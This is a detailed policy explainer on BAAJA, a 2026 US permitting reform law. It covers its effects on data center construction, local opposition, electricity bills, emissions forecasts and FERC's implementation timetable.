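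Wyden blamed Republicans, writing that they were "too afraid to stand up to Trump." Republicans controlled the Senate, but the two Democrats among the bill's four main sponsors also had reason to avoid the vote. Data centers were so unpopular that a ban might have passed, and Trump might then have withdrawn his support for the bill.

The objection delayed the bill by less than a day. The Senate passed it on November 19 without a roll-call vote on Wyden's amendment. Both Oregon senators voted against the bill. LegiList's summary of the Senate-passed text does not mention a ban, and the House accepted that text unchanged.

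The amendment would have stopped a small part of the industry's growth, because most developers don't need public land. It would still have mattered in places such as Nevada, where the federal government owns about 80 percent of the land. Congress could pass a ban later, but it would have to decide what to do about projects that already had permits.

### Is BAAJA a fast track for data centers?

Earthjustice warned in *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026) that BAAJA would speed up pipelines, mines, power plants and data centers at the expense of clean water, tribal rights and wildlife. The law creates no special approval process for data centers, so the argument depends on their power supply, where it is fairly strong. If a company can count on getting a pipeline, more sites become worth starting. Lenders may also charge less, because a lawsuit over a poor NEPA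 study can no longer stop the pipeline.

The Center for Western Priorities based its case on statements by the bill's supporters. Alan Armstrong, a Republican senator from Oklahoma who used to run the pipeline company Williams, helped negotiate the bill. He told the Senate that if the bill failed, American leadership in data centers and AI would go "right out the door." Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, warned an industry audience against local bans on data center construction and said that "the answer is to build more energy."

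These remarks show what two influential supporters wanted the bill to do, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do. Armstrong and Guthrie were trying to win votes from people who like data centers. Sen. Whitehouse was also appealing to his audience when he told people who dislike data centers that the same bill was a "whack" against the industry.

Evergreen Action argued the opposite in a page titled *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center Bill*. It mainly argues that data centers are already growing quickly without the law, powered mostly by gas. Pipelines already get through federal review fairly fast, so BAAJA can speed them up only a little. It can speed up power lines much more, which would let data centers connect to wind and solar farms instead of building their own gas plants. The law also makes data centers pay more for the grid.

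This is a good argument about which source of power gains more in the long run. But some companies want power before the new lines open, so the law's first effect on data centers could be more gas power, even if its later effect is more clean power.

Evergreen also accepts much of what opponents say about speed. If the law opens up the grid "for data centers or anyone else," as Evergreen put it, some data centers will open sooner. Evergreen thinks that is acceptable if they use cleaner power and pay their share. Earthjustice thinks the damage to environmental law is too great. Cha and Kircher objected that voters do not want the faster buildout.

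All of these groups were describing changes to federal law. *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (Camacho, 2026) lists community input among the scholars' main concerns. People near a pipeline or a federal site have lost some of their say, but people near an ordinary data center have lost much less, because the decision to approve one was never federal.

### What states and towns still decide

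BAAJA limits states' power to challenge projects over water quality or delay interstate power lines. But a developer still needs land that the local government has zoned for a data center, and often a state air permit, a water supply and a contract with a state-regulated utility. Some states also require their own environmental review. The Compute Law Blog pointed out that California's review law still applies to a data center even if a federal agency has used a categorical exclusion.

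Mariel Nanasi runs New Energy Economy, a group fighting an Oracle data center in New Mexico. "We still have the power to block many destructive projects," she told Liu and colleagues. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club lawyer, is helping challenge the gas plants that would power Meta's data center in Louisiana. He said BAAJA would do nothing to slow such campaigns, and that his case relies heavily on state law.

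#### The November votes

On November 3, voters used these local powers to approve more than 40 measures to pause or restrict data center construction, including at least 17 complete bans, Liu and colleagues reported. More places will hold special elections on similar restrictions in early 2027.

Forty places are few in a country with more than 3,000 counties, but bans there can still matter because good sites are scarce. An AI data center needs a lot of land close to a strong power line, and often water as well. A developer that loses in one town can try the next, but one ban near a suitable substation can block more construction than ten bans elsewhere.

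Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. In at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, Democrats won governorships after campaigning to pause or restrict data center development, for example by requiring renewable energy. Georgia and Texas are two of the industry's most important markets. BAAJA also does less to speed up power line construction in Texas, so a developer there could face new state limits without much federal help.

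A governor usually cannot stop construction alone. A moratorium or a renewable energy requirement would normally need a vote of the legislature. But governors can slow a project, since in many states they appoint the officials who issue air permits or regulate utilities. They can also ask legislators to end the tax breaks that most states give data centers. The new governors will probably scale back some of their campaign promises once they hear from construction unions and from towns that want the tax revenue.

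#### Public opinion

In a Heatmap survey, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. In a September 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, about three in five said they would not want a new one in their community. The wording may explain part of the difference, because not wanting something is milder than opposing it, and "near your home" is closer than "in your community."

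Surveys of this kind can overstate how many people will fight a real project. Many people who dislike the idea of a data center never go to a zoning meeting, and others change their minds when they learn how much it would pay in taxes. But a few dozen angry residents may be enough to persuade officials in a small county to vote no.

Local opposition seems to affect many more data center projects than the federal approvals BAAJA makes easier. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centers, representing about $198 billion in planned investment, that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. The count combines short delays with cancellations, and some of these projects may have had other problems. Even so, it is more than six times the number of data center campuses proposed on Bureau of Land Management land.

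### Help for towns that are asked to host one

BAAJA's Data Center Community Assistance Program offers technical help to local governments assessing proposals. Evergreen Action counts the program among the law's benefits and says it will help communities evaluate projects "before they say yes." Liu and colleagues wrote that the details remain unclear.

Besides checking a developer's figures for power demand, federal experts could tell a county board whether the cooling system needs as little water as the developer claims, or how loud a row of turbines will be half a mile away at night. They could also suggest conditions that other counties have imposed successfully.

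Technical help will not give a county new power to demand information. Some developers have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning even the company's name until late in the process. Amazon has stopped using these agreements for pending projects, according to Liu and colleagues, but BAAJA does not appear to prohibit other companies from using them.

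The program's effect on the speed of approvals is hard to predict. A board may approve a project it would otherwise have rejected out of caution because it now trusts the numbers, but it may also learn that the numbers are wrong and reject a project it would have approved. Residents may also distrust the experts, because the same federal government is promoting data centers.

Money from the developer may do more to change votes. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer more to communities that can otherwise exercise what he called an "effective social veto." His examples were paved roads, a new school or ballpark, and hospital improvements. Residents can see these improvements, which cost little compared with a project worth billions. But they do not reduce the noise from the turbines, and a family living beside the site may get little use from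 a ballpark.

### Which obstacle matters most?

An AI company needs local consent, equipment and power before it can open a data center, and the waits overlap. Rough figures for each show how little of the total BAAJA affects directly:

| What the developer needs | Usual wait | Does BAAJA shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal permit for the data center | None at most sites | Yes, where one is needed |
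| Local zoning approval | Months, though the answer may be no | No |
| Large transformers | About two and a half years in 2025 | No |
| Large gas turbines | Three years or more | No |
| Grid connection | Up to five to ten years | Partly, and mostly in the 2030s |

The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated the transformer figure. The turbine wait reflects the order books of the few companies that make large turbines. By the end of 2025, those order books were nearly full through 2028. Permitting laws cannot shorten either wait, since the factories are already busy. If BAAJA leads companies to start more power lines and gas plants at once, the waits could get longer.

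The range for grid connections comes from a House science committee hearing, as described in JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. That range is too long for a site with spare capacity nearby, where a utility may need only a year or two. The DATA Act, a separate proposal, would let companies build private, off-grid power systems exempt from federal utility regulation. JD Supra noted that the DATA Act would not change state and local rules about where to build either.

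Once AI companies have a site, getting a grid connection probably delays them most. Many have proposed their own gas plants because a utility could not connect them soon enough, even though power from such plants usually costs more than grid power.

Local consent differs from the other requirements because a refusal can end a project that meets all of them. It has also become harder to get in the past year, while companies have found ways around the slow grid, such as buying turbines, paying for a substation or moving some of their computing to another region. They can't buy zoning approval in the same way, and in a growing number of places voters have taken the decision away from the officials a company might have persuaded.

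Liu and colleagues reported that BAAJA could intensify the backlash against data centers. If the law gets more power lines and pipelines built, developers will have more places where a data center is technically possible, and they will ask more towns for permission. Residents who can no longer stop a pipeline with a NEPA lawsuit may instead use the zoning hearing to fight the data center that the pipeline would supply.

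## What will the law do to energy bills, investment and emissions?

The available forecasts suggest that by 2040 BAAJA could save a typical household a few dollars a month on electricity and cut US greenhouse gas emissions by up to about 2.5 percent. The administration expects larger benefits, and the White House titled its announcement *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). The most detailed forecast covers the bill as introduced, and no published model appears to cover the text Trump signed.

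### The $1.5 trillion claim

Jarrod Agen, the White House energy official, told reporters that the law would unlock $1.5 trillion "in energy investment that is lingering in the bureaucracy of government," ABC News reported. *Trump will sign a bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, attributed a similar claim to administration officials, who called the investment new. Neither account gives a source for the number.

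The most likely source is *Unlocking US federal permitting*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that projects worth $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion were waiting for federal permits. The Business Roundtable, a lobbying group for chief executives, used the $1.5 trillion figure in *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster*, along with other numbers that match McKinsey's, such as 650 waiting projects and enough power for 38 million to 54 million homes.

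If the White House's number does come from McKinsey, it covers eight sectors, including manufacturing and mining, and counts projects that companies had already proposed. Many of those projects would still get built without BAAJA, but later. The number would therefore not be a forecast of new energy investment.

McKinsey estimated that $240 billion to $280 billion of projects enter federal permitting each year and stay there for an average of four to five years, weighted by value. At $260 billion a year and a wait of 4.5 years, about $1.2 trillion of projects are waiting at any time. Cutting the wait by one year would let companies start about $260 billion of projects sooner. After that, projects would leave permitting at the old rate of $260 billion a year, unless the shorter wait led companies to propose more of them. The government would have to eliminate the wait to release the full $1.2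 trillion.

McKinsey estimated that cutting permitting time by a year would yield at least $22 billion in returns on invested capital. That figure better measures the benefit of faster permitting than the total value of the projects waiting for permits.

### The White House economists' forecast

The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, published a more careful estimate on October 28, *The Economic Benefits of Permitting Reform*. It assumes that environmental impact statements will take two years on average. EconoTimes' *CEA Projects Long-Run U.S. Output Gains of Up to $164 Billion* (2026) reported these long-run results:

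| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Economic output | $82 billion to $164 billion more (0.28 to 0.56 percent) |
| Federal tax revenue | $14 billion to $28 billion more |
| Average household's real wages | $306 to $637 more |
| Average household's electric bills | $178 to $251 less |
| Average household's other expenses | $125 to $176 less |

The council expects almost no change in output for the first three years. In its model, nine-tenths of the full gain would arrive after about 18 years, in the mid-2040s.

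A bigger problem is that the council compared its two-year average with the 4.2-year average for impact statements published in 2022. The median had already fallen to 2.2 years by 2024, so some of the forecast improvement probably came before BAAJA, even allowing for the difference between a median and an average. EconoTimes noted that the council did not say whether its two-year figure reflects the new bill, the existing limit or both.

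The council also modeled an average review of one year, which would raise annual output by $120 billion to $243 billion. In both scenarios, each year cut from the average adds roughly $37 billion to $75 billion to annual output. If the average had already fallen to three years by the time Trump signed the law, cutting it to two would add less than half of what the council forecast.

The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out environmental assessments, categorical exclusions and any savings from fewer lawsuits. Bagley, a law professor, concluded in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (2026), a review of the research, that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from agencies and developers protecting themselves against a loss in court by writing longer studies and avoiding projects that are likely to draw a lawsuit. He expected little from time limits or shorter deadlines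 to sue, and more from changes that make lawsuits less of a threat. BAAJA includes both kinds of change. On his reasoning, the rule that keeps a permit in force after a NEPA violation could matter more than the faster reviews the council modeled.

Bagley also warned that existing studies don't allow a reliable estimate of what permitting costs. Researchers can measure how long a project waited, but they can't easily count the projects that nobody proposed because the wait looked too long. All the dollar figures for permitting reform, including McKinsey's, have this problem.

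There is less evidence on jobs. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) promised "more American jobs," and the Business Roundtable said permitting reform would support millions of jobs. Building power lines and pipelines employs people, but electricians and line workers are already in short supply. Some of the workers would therefore come from other projects, and the law might raise their wages more than it raises total employment.

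### What the energy models found

According to NRDC, four groups have modeled how the bill would affect the power system: NRDC itself, Rhodium Group, Resources for the Future, and a partnership of Greenline and the climate group C2ES. Rhodium's model covers the whole economy, while those of NRDC and Resources for the Future cover only the power sector. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* models only some aspects of the package, using a range of gas prices and renewable technology costs.

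Rhodium's study is the most useful for comparing costs and benefits because it includes gas pipelines and exports as well as power lines. King and colleagues compared the introduced bill with current policy and found these changes:

| Result in 2040 | Change because of BAAJA | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity bill | $50 to $78 a year less | About $4 to $6.50 a month |
| Clean power capacity | 17 to 249 gigawatts more, built through 2040 | A large reactor is about 1 gigawatt |
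| US greenhouse gas emissions | 5 million to 148 million metric tons a year less | About 0.1 to 2.5 percent of current emissions |
| Exports of liquefied natural gas | 8 to 15 percent more | Beyond growth of 76 to 145 percent under current policy |

Emissions cuts over the whole period could reach 1.5 billion tons, or about three months of current US emissions. Companies would build power lines between regions at nearly three times the very low average rate of the past decade or more.

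The savings on energy bills come from easier permitting, which lets cheaper power plants connect to the grid, and from data centers paying costs that other customers would otherwise share. The extra payments that Grid Strategies expects from data centers come to only about a dollar a month per household, so cheaper power probably accounts for much of the rest. The council's forecast of $178 to $251 is more than three times Rhodium's. The two forecasts cover different provisions and periods, but Rhodium's is the better guide because it is based on specific changes in the legislation rather than an assumed review time.

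BAAJA can make clean energy easier to connect, but how much gets built will depend largely on the prices of gas and solar panels. Projections of that amount vary widely. According to NRDC's summary, Rhodium's low-emissions case combines expensive gas with cheap renewables, and its high-emissions case combines cheap gas, expensive renewables, faster economic growth and more export terminals. Developers fill the new lines with wind and solar power when gas is expensive, but build far fewer wind and solar farms when it is cheap, even with the lines in place.

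#### Evidence from the 2024 bill

RMI (2024), a clean energy research group, estimated how much the transmission sections of Manchin and Barrasso's permitting bill would cut emissions. It multiplied the amount of new transmission, in terawatt-miles, by the clean energy that each terawatt-mile would make possible, and then by the emissions that each unit of that energy would displace. A line that can carry 1 gigawatt for 1,000 miles provides one terawatt-mile.

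Suppose a new 3-gigawatt line carries 10 million megawatt-hours a year. A gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about 1 ton. The effect on emissions depends on where the power comes from and what it replaces:

| The line carries | It replaces | Change in annual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | Coal power | 10 million tons less |
| Wind power | Gas power | 4 million tons less |
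| Wind power | Nothing, because it serves new demand | None |
| Gas power | Coal power | 6 million tons less |
| Gas power | Nothing, because it serves new demand | 4 million tons more |

RMI's method covers the first two rows. It assumes that the new lines carry clean energy and that this energy displaces dirtier power, so the result can only be a reduction in emissions. That was reasonable for studying transmission, but analyzing a bill that also speeds up gas pipelines requires a wider model.

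RMI also assumed that the 2024 bill would push regions to aim for a minimum amount of transmission capacity between them, set in proportion to their peak demand and raised as demand grew. BAAJA requires only joint planning, so RMI's results would overstate its benefits if regions don't build what they plan.

#### How well the results fit the final law

Rhodium's transmission results probably still apply reasonably well, because the November 7 rewrite kept the main transmission sections and a model of the national grid can't capture small changes in their wording. The number of lines companies will build under either version is more uncertain.

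The forecast for household bills is less certain because King and colleagues assumed that other customers would pay none of the data centers' costs. If FERC writes a weaker rule, or if Congress exempts cloud computing through S. 5848, other customers will save less.

### Oil, gas, mining, geothermal and hydropower

BAAJA's title on energy permitting mostly concerns projects that need federal land or a federal license. According to the Congressional Research Service, the introduced version also had a part on hiring and keeping staff. King and colleagues focused on power lines, gas pipelines and protections for ratepayers, so their results probably don't cover most of this title.

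Federal land and waters supply about a quarter of US oil and a smaller share of its gas. BAAJA removes the federal permit requirement for some drilling on nonfederal land. A company can start a well on a private ranch and turn it sideways underground into minerals that the government owns. That used to require a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, even if most of the oil was privately owned. Skipping the permit saves the company time, but how much it drills usually depends more on oil prices.

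Easier leasing will probably have a small effect on emissions in the next few years. Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025 already required regular lease sales on federal land and 30 in the Gulf, so companies would have had plenty of acreage without BAAJA. Oil also trades on a world market, so some of the extra production would replace oil from other countries.

Pipelines matter more for gas, because producers in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have more of it than existing pipelines can carry. A new pipeline can raise production and lower prices where the gas is delivered. If it leads to an export terminal, the gas goes abroad and domestic buyers have to compete with foreign buyers for it. National totals usually count emissions where the fuel is burned, so Rhodium's estimate of US emissions would not include most of the carbon dioxide from the extra exports. Whether those exports raise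 global emissions depends on whether the gas replaces coal or renewables abroad.

The mining changes cover some facilities that support a mine. In 2022 an appeals court ruled that a company could not dump waste rock from a planned Arizona copper mine on federal land where it had no valid mining claim. The 2024 permitting bill would have let companies claim extra land for waste and processing, and BAAJA's changes probably address the same problem. McKinsey found that mining projects, weighted by investment, spend an average of eight to nine years in permitting, about twice the average for all sectors. New mines could eventually supply more copper for power lines and lithium for batteries, but hardly any will open soon enough to affect electricity bills this decade.

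Geothermal plants supply less than 1 percent of US electricity, but they could gain more from faster permitting than that share suggests. Most of the best sites are on federal land in the West, where a single project may need separate environmental reviews for exploration, drilling, construction and its power line. Geothermal plants run day and night, which suits data centers. Newer companies use drilling methods from the oil industry to reach underground heat in more places, and saving a few years on each project could help them cut their costs.

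The law's main benefit for hydropower may be keeping existing dams in operation. FERC licenses most hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own, usually for 30 to 50 years, and renewing a license can take seven years or more. Some owners of small dams give up their licenses because renewal costs more than the electricity is worth. Faster renewal could keep those plants running, but it would give less time to people who want better fish passage or the removal of a dam.

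### Why climate groups split

Groups on both sides wanted more power lines. NRDC says it hoped to support the bill and worked with senators on changes, but most of those changes were left out. NRDC found "modest potential emissions benefits" from transmission reform in its analysis.

The two sides disagreed about what companies would build first and whether the gain was worth the damage to environmental law. Evergreen Action expected the law to help clean energy most because power lines had been much harder to permit than pipelines. Heather O'Neill, who leads the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United, agreed. She said slow procedures had kept clean projects "from getting their electrons on the grid," ABC News reported.

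Opponents noted that the Trump administration would be issuing permits until January 2029. At the signing, Trump promised new pipelines, power plants and refineries, according to Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026). A pipeline approved in 2027 could be carrying gas before he leaves office, while a long power line that enters planning now probably won't open until the mid-2030s. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, and the law's protection for existing permits will make it harder for the next president to stop one.

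The opponents are probably right about the next few years, but the supporters have the better argument after that, because later administrations will decide on most of the wind and solar farms that the new lines would serve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America Just Passed the Most Important Energy Law in a Generation* (2026) similarly suggests that the law could be "a bigger deal for energy and climate than Obamacare was for health reform," but only if the Trump administration carries it out in good faith.

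Part of the split is over issues other than carbon emissions. NRDC pointed out that all the modeling, including its own, leaves out the bill's effects on health and its other environmental harms. A group could accept Rhodium's best case and still oppose the law because of its effects on wetlands, endangered species or tribal consultation. Supporters can reply that climate change also damages wetlands and endangers species.

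Heatmap described the vote as a break between some Democrats and the environmental nonprofits that used to count on them. But labor unions, which have been allied with the party for longer, sided with those Democrats.

### Assumptions that could reverse the results

All of Rhodium's cases show lower emissions and electricity bills. NRDC argued that other models tend to use the same electricity demand, fuel costs and construction costs with and without the bill. Using the same assumptions makes it easier to isolate the effect of a new power line, but leaves out the possibility that BAAJA itself leads to more data centers or cheaper gas.

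A little extra demand would cancel the 5-million-ton emissions cut at the low end of Rhodium's range. Running a data center like Colossus 2 on gas for a year, at the computing load estimated earlier, would emit about 3.3 million tons of carbon dioxide. If BAAJA led companies to build two more of these than they otherwise would have, the extra emissions would be 6.6 million tons. It would take about 45 of them to cancel the 148-million-ton cut at the high end.

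Companies have already proposed far more gas power than that. If they completed all the gas plants planned for data center sites, US power emissions would rise about 10 percent from 2025 levels, according to a BloombergNEF report cited by Liu and colleagues. That is roughly 150 million tons a year, about the same as the largest cut Rhodium expects from BAAJA. Companies planned these plants before the law passed and won't build all of them, so the BloombergNEF figure doesn't measure the law's effect. But it shows how much emissions depend on whether BAAJA helps developers finish the gas plants or gives them grid power soon enough that they cancel some.

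To test the pessimistic case, NRDC modeled a high-emissions scenario that combines BAAJA with cheaper gas, more demand from data centers and federal obstruction of renewables through 2028. It is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the law, because NRDC did not run the same scenario without BAAJA and acknowledged that the law might not be fully responsible for those conditions. If gas is cheap and demand is high for other reasons, emissions will be high with or without the law, and the new power lines could still reduce them.

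Three assumptions matter for the direction of the result, and a fourth mainly changes its size:

- Data center demand: Extra data centers running on gas can turn a small cut in emissions into an increase. Extra data centers running on new wind or solar power add much less.
- Gas prices: More pipelines can make gas cheaper for power plants, which helps gas replace coal but also helps it compete with wind and solar. More exports push the price the other way.
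- Federal permits for renewables: If the administration keeps blocking wind and solar farms, fewer will be ready when the new lines open. A two-year delay does limited damage to results for 2040, but a longer one could leave the lines carrying mostly gas power.
- Tariffs: NRDC assumed in all its cases that tariffs would keep raising the cost of power plants and lines through 2040. That would shrink the benefits, since companies would build less.

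A small rise in electricity prices could also cancel the savings on bills. An average home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so an increase of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $52 to its annual bill, enough to cancel the low end of Rhodium's estimated savings. An increase of three-quarters of a cent would cancel the high end. Demand from new data centers could raise prices by that much in some regions, especially while the new lines are still under construction. Rhodium's estimate also excludes gas heating costs, which could rise if exports push up gas prices.

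## What has to happen before the law works as written?

Some of BAAJA took effect when Trump signed it on December 3, 2026, but many of its grid provisions depend on rules that FERC has yet to write. Other federal agencies have until June 1, 2027, to revise their NEPA procedures. The new transmission charge for data centers may not appear on customers' bills until 2029.

### The timetable

A federal law takes effect when the president signs it unless the text sets another date. The limits on NEPA lawsuits and the protection for existing permits therefore presumably apply already. So do the exclusions Congress wrote into the statute, such as the one for putting better wires on existing towers.

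The other dates count from the signing:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 (60 days) | Common data standards for permit records |
| March 3, 2027 (90 days) | The main permitting agencies' plans for digital systems |
| March 3, 2027 (three months) | FERC's proposed rule on data center costs |
| June 1, 2027 (180 days) | Revised NEPA procedures at every agency, and basic digital tools |
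| December 3, 2027 (one year) | FERC action on several grid rules |
| About March 3, 2028 | FERC's final rule on data center costs |

After the signing, Joule Post reported the June 1 deadline for NEPA procedures. The digital deadlines come from *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson, 2026), which describes the bill as it was introduced, so the November 7 rewrite may have changed them. The FERC deadlines come from *Congress notched the permitting reform win*, by Politico reporters Camacho and Tamborrino (2026). The last date is based on FERC taking its full three months to propose the rule and then a full year to finish it.

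The agencies have had recent practice at rewriting their procedures. The White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA rules on April 11, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*, and several large departments published their own within three months. In June 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed revising its procedures again, with what it called "minor changes" (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*). So 180 days is probably enough time to write new procedures, but it leaves little time for public comment, and skipping that step would give opponents a reason to sue.

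### Projects already under review

How the law applies to an existing project depends on how far along it is. The rule is clearest for permits, since the ban on revoking them covers any in effect on or after November 6, 2026.

The deadline for suing is less clear when an agency granted an approval a year or two ago and nobody has challenged it yet. Opponents may have expected six years to sue. Courts are usually reluctant to let a new deadline immediately bar an existing claim, so a judge might start the 150 days on December 3, which would give opponents until early May 2027.

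The best guide to how the law will apply to unfinished environmental reviews is what happened after Congress last amended NEPA, in 2023. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)* left each agency to decide how the changes applied to its ongoing reviews. *Congress Passed Permitting Reform. What Comes Next?* (Fulcer, 2026), a consultant's guide, advises developers with pending applications to ask the lead agency which requirements apply and whether their schedule has to change.

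Suppose the Bureau of Land Management published a draft impact statement for a power line in October 2026. It could finish the study under its old procedures or cut the final version down to what BAAJA requires. Cutting it would save work, but opponents could complain that the public had commented on a different study. A developer whose project is close to a decision may prefer that the bureau keep to the old procedures.

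New applications will get the full benefit of the law. The one-year and two-year limits on studies remain, but Fulcer wrote that BAAJA changes which event starts them. According to Johansson, the introduced bill also gave agencies a year to issue permits for complete applications that need neither type of study. Developers will therefore care more about when an agency accepts their application as complete. An agency that dislikes a project could delay that step by repeatedly asking for more information, though the new deadlines for nearly every stage of a review should make this harder.

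### FERC's eight rules

BAAJA directs FERC to write at least eight rules, Camacho and Tamborrino reported. Matthew Christiansen, a former FERC general counsel, told them it was "the most significant workload ever put on FERC — full stop."

The rule on data center costs has the first deadline. Within a year of the signing, FERC also has to act on three other subjects:

- Grid-enhancing technologies, which are devices and software that let existing lines carry more power. For example, a sensor can show that a line has room for more current on a cold, windy day.
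- Automation of the engineering studies that new power plants need before they can connect.
- The process that lets states refer a utility to FERC for enforcement.

FERC must also write rules for joint planning between regions. According to Lala, the bill as introduced gave FERC other tasks, such as opening wholesale power markets to small sources like home batteries.

These are short deadlines by FERC's standards. The commission took 13 months to turn its 2022 proposal on connecting new power plants into a final rule, and about two years to go from proposal to final rule on Order 1920. A final rule does not change anyone's bill until utilities and grid operators file new rates and terms and FERC approves them. Under Order 1920 they had roughly a year to file, and several got more time. On a similar schedule, a data center rule that FERC finishes in March 2028 would take effect in 2029.

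FERC also has unfinished work on large loads. In June 2026 it decided against a nationwide rule and told each grid operator to defend its existing rules or propose new ones, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Speed to Power*. Congress has now ordered a nationwide rule on costs, so a grid operator that wins approval for its own terms in 2027 may have to change them a year later.

#### What will come first

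According to Latitude Media's summary of *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026), the main question for the commission is what to prioritize. The deadlines partly settle this, because the rule on data center costs is due first. That rule should also be one of the easier ones to start, because FERC has already collected comments on who should pay for large loads.

FERC may put off the planning rules. Camacho and Tamborrino mention no deadline for them, though they may do more than any other rule to get long transmission lines built. If FERC finishes them in 2028 and the regions take a year to file their methods, the first joint plans would probably come out in 2030 or later, and a line that depended on one would open in the late 2030s. FERC could avoid some of this delay by proposing the planning rules at the same time as the data center rule, if it has enough people to work on both.

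#### Staff and commissioners

FERC lost more than 10 percent of its staff in 2025 and now has about 1,500 employees. Devin Hartman, who runs the Lighthouse Energy Institute, a think tank, said the staff "were already struggling" and would depend on outside groups to help check ideas. Asked about staffing, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the commission was "poised to deliver efficient, transparent decisions."

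Relying on outside groups favors those that can afford engineers and lawyers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it would work with FERC, Congress and state regulators "to refine and improve upon" the data center provisions. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, also plans to take part. State ratepayer advocates can file comments too, but most have small offices and may have to respond to several proposals at once.

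The commission has five seats, and no party can hold more than three. Swett is a Trump appointee. Commissioner Lindsay See, a Republican, said on December 2 that "BAAJA implementation is our 2027 agenda." Commissioner David LaCerte argued in Howland's *FERC's LaCerte weighs in on midterms, PJM and utility monopolies* (2026) that the only way out of "the affordability mess is by building more things." That suggests some support for moving quickly on power lines.

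One commissioner's term ends each June 30. The next expires between the proposed and final versions of the data center rule, and Trump's nominee for the seat will need confirmation from the new Democratic Senate.

### Staffing at the other agencies

The agencies that issue permits are also short-staffed. The Interior Department, for example, lost thousands of employees in 2025. Understaffing does not excuse a late review under BAAJA, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The exceptions cover events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks, and the agency has to prove them by "clear and convincing evidence."

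The law includes some help with staffing. The energy permitting title of the introduced bill had a part on hiring and retention, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the nuclear title of the November 7 rewrite lists a section on pay for career appointees. But the money for new hires or higher pay still depends on annual spending bills.

Hiring also takes time. Federal agencies have recently needed about 100 days on average to fill a job. At that pace, a biologist hired for a job advertised on the day of the signing would start around mid-March, and would then have to learn both the old and new procedures.

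The new exclusions should reduce the number of full studies that agency staff have to write, but this will help most after the first year or two. Until then, the same staff have to rewrite their procedures, finish the reviews they have started and meet new deadlines on incoming applications.

### Digital review systems

Federal agencies often keep permit records in separate systems that cannot exchange data. A developer may have to submit the same map several times, and a reviewer at one agency may not know that another has a newer version.

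BAAJA requires common standards for this information. Under the introduced bill, as Johansson described it, the digital tools would screen projects automatically, map where their effects might occur, track document versions and help analyze public comments. Johansson warned that automated screening cannot show whether the developer's information was accurate.

If the final law kept the deadlines in the bill as introduced, the main agencies will submit their plans on March 3 and need working tools by June 1. That leaves 90 days to buy or build software, which often takes the government years. Agencies that already have usable systems may meet the deadline, while others will probably adapt what they have and add features later.

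The comment tools need particular care because BAAJA limits NEPA lawsuits to people who commented. A large project can draw tens of thousands of comments, many of them copies of a form letter, and software can save weeks by grouping them. But if the software groups a farmer's specific complaint about drainage with the form letters, the agency may never answer it. The farmer would then have good grounds to sue, and the agency might have to redo part of the study.

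### Delay by the administration

While senators were still negotiating the bill, the administration loosened some of its limits on wind farms on land, according to *What to watch as the permitting bill heads to Trump* (Geman, 2026). It is uncertain whether it will go further. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, told Geman that the law does not guarantee "even-handed" treatment but offers tools to deal with bias.

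Rep. Josh Harder was more confident, saying the administration would "pay a very high price" if it continued its "political vendetta against solar and wind projects" (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting bill heads to Trump’s desk as Democrats eye additional reforms*).

Groetzinger (2026) wrote in *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* that a developer can collect 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs if it proves that an agency interfered with its permit in "bad faith," a term the law does not define. For a $5 billion wind farm, that would be $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

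By her account, the separate compensation rule for a pattern of refusals also covers deliberate delay, which would mean an agency could not avoid it by leaving applications unanswered. Developers would have to show that officials refused or delayed their industry's permits on purpose, and more often than over the past decade. The ten-year comparison may weaken the rule, because the normal rate would then include the administration's obstruction of wind and solar in 2025 and 2026.

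Collecting the money will also take years, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. The next administration may have to pay for what this one does, so the threat of payment will probably influence officials less than Harder expects.

The White House can also slow FERC. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review before publishing them. The president's staff could use that review to delay a rule or to push for changes that favor gas over wind.

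### Challenges from courts and states

As of December 5, no state, company or advocacy group appears to have announced a lawsuit against BAAJA itself. The Democratic attorneys general who asked Congress in November to revise the bill are obvious candidates to sue, but their request was not a threat to do so.

The rules that agencies write under the law are more likely targets. Since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, judges have decided for themselves what such laws mean. Vague phrases such as "direct harm" and "any applicable law or regulation" therefore matter more. FERC's See, a former litigator, said in Howland's *FERC's See on large loads, Western markets and affordability* (2026) that "uncertainty in legal statutes" was one of the biggest causes of cost and delay. BAAJA will probably add to that uncertainty until courts issue their first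 decisions.

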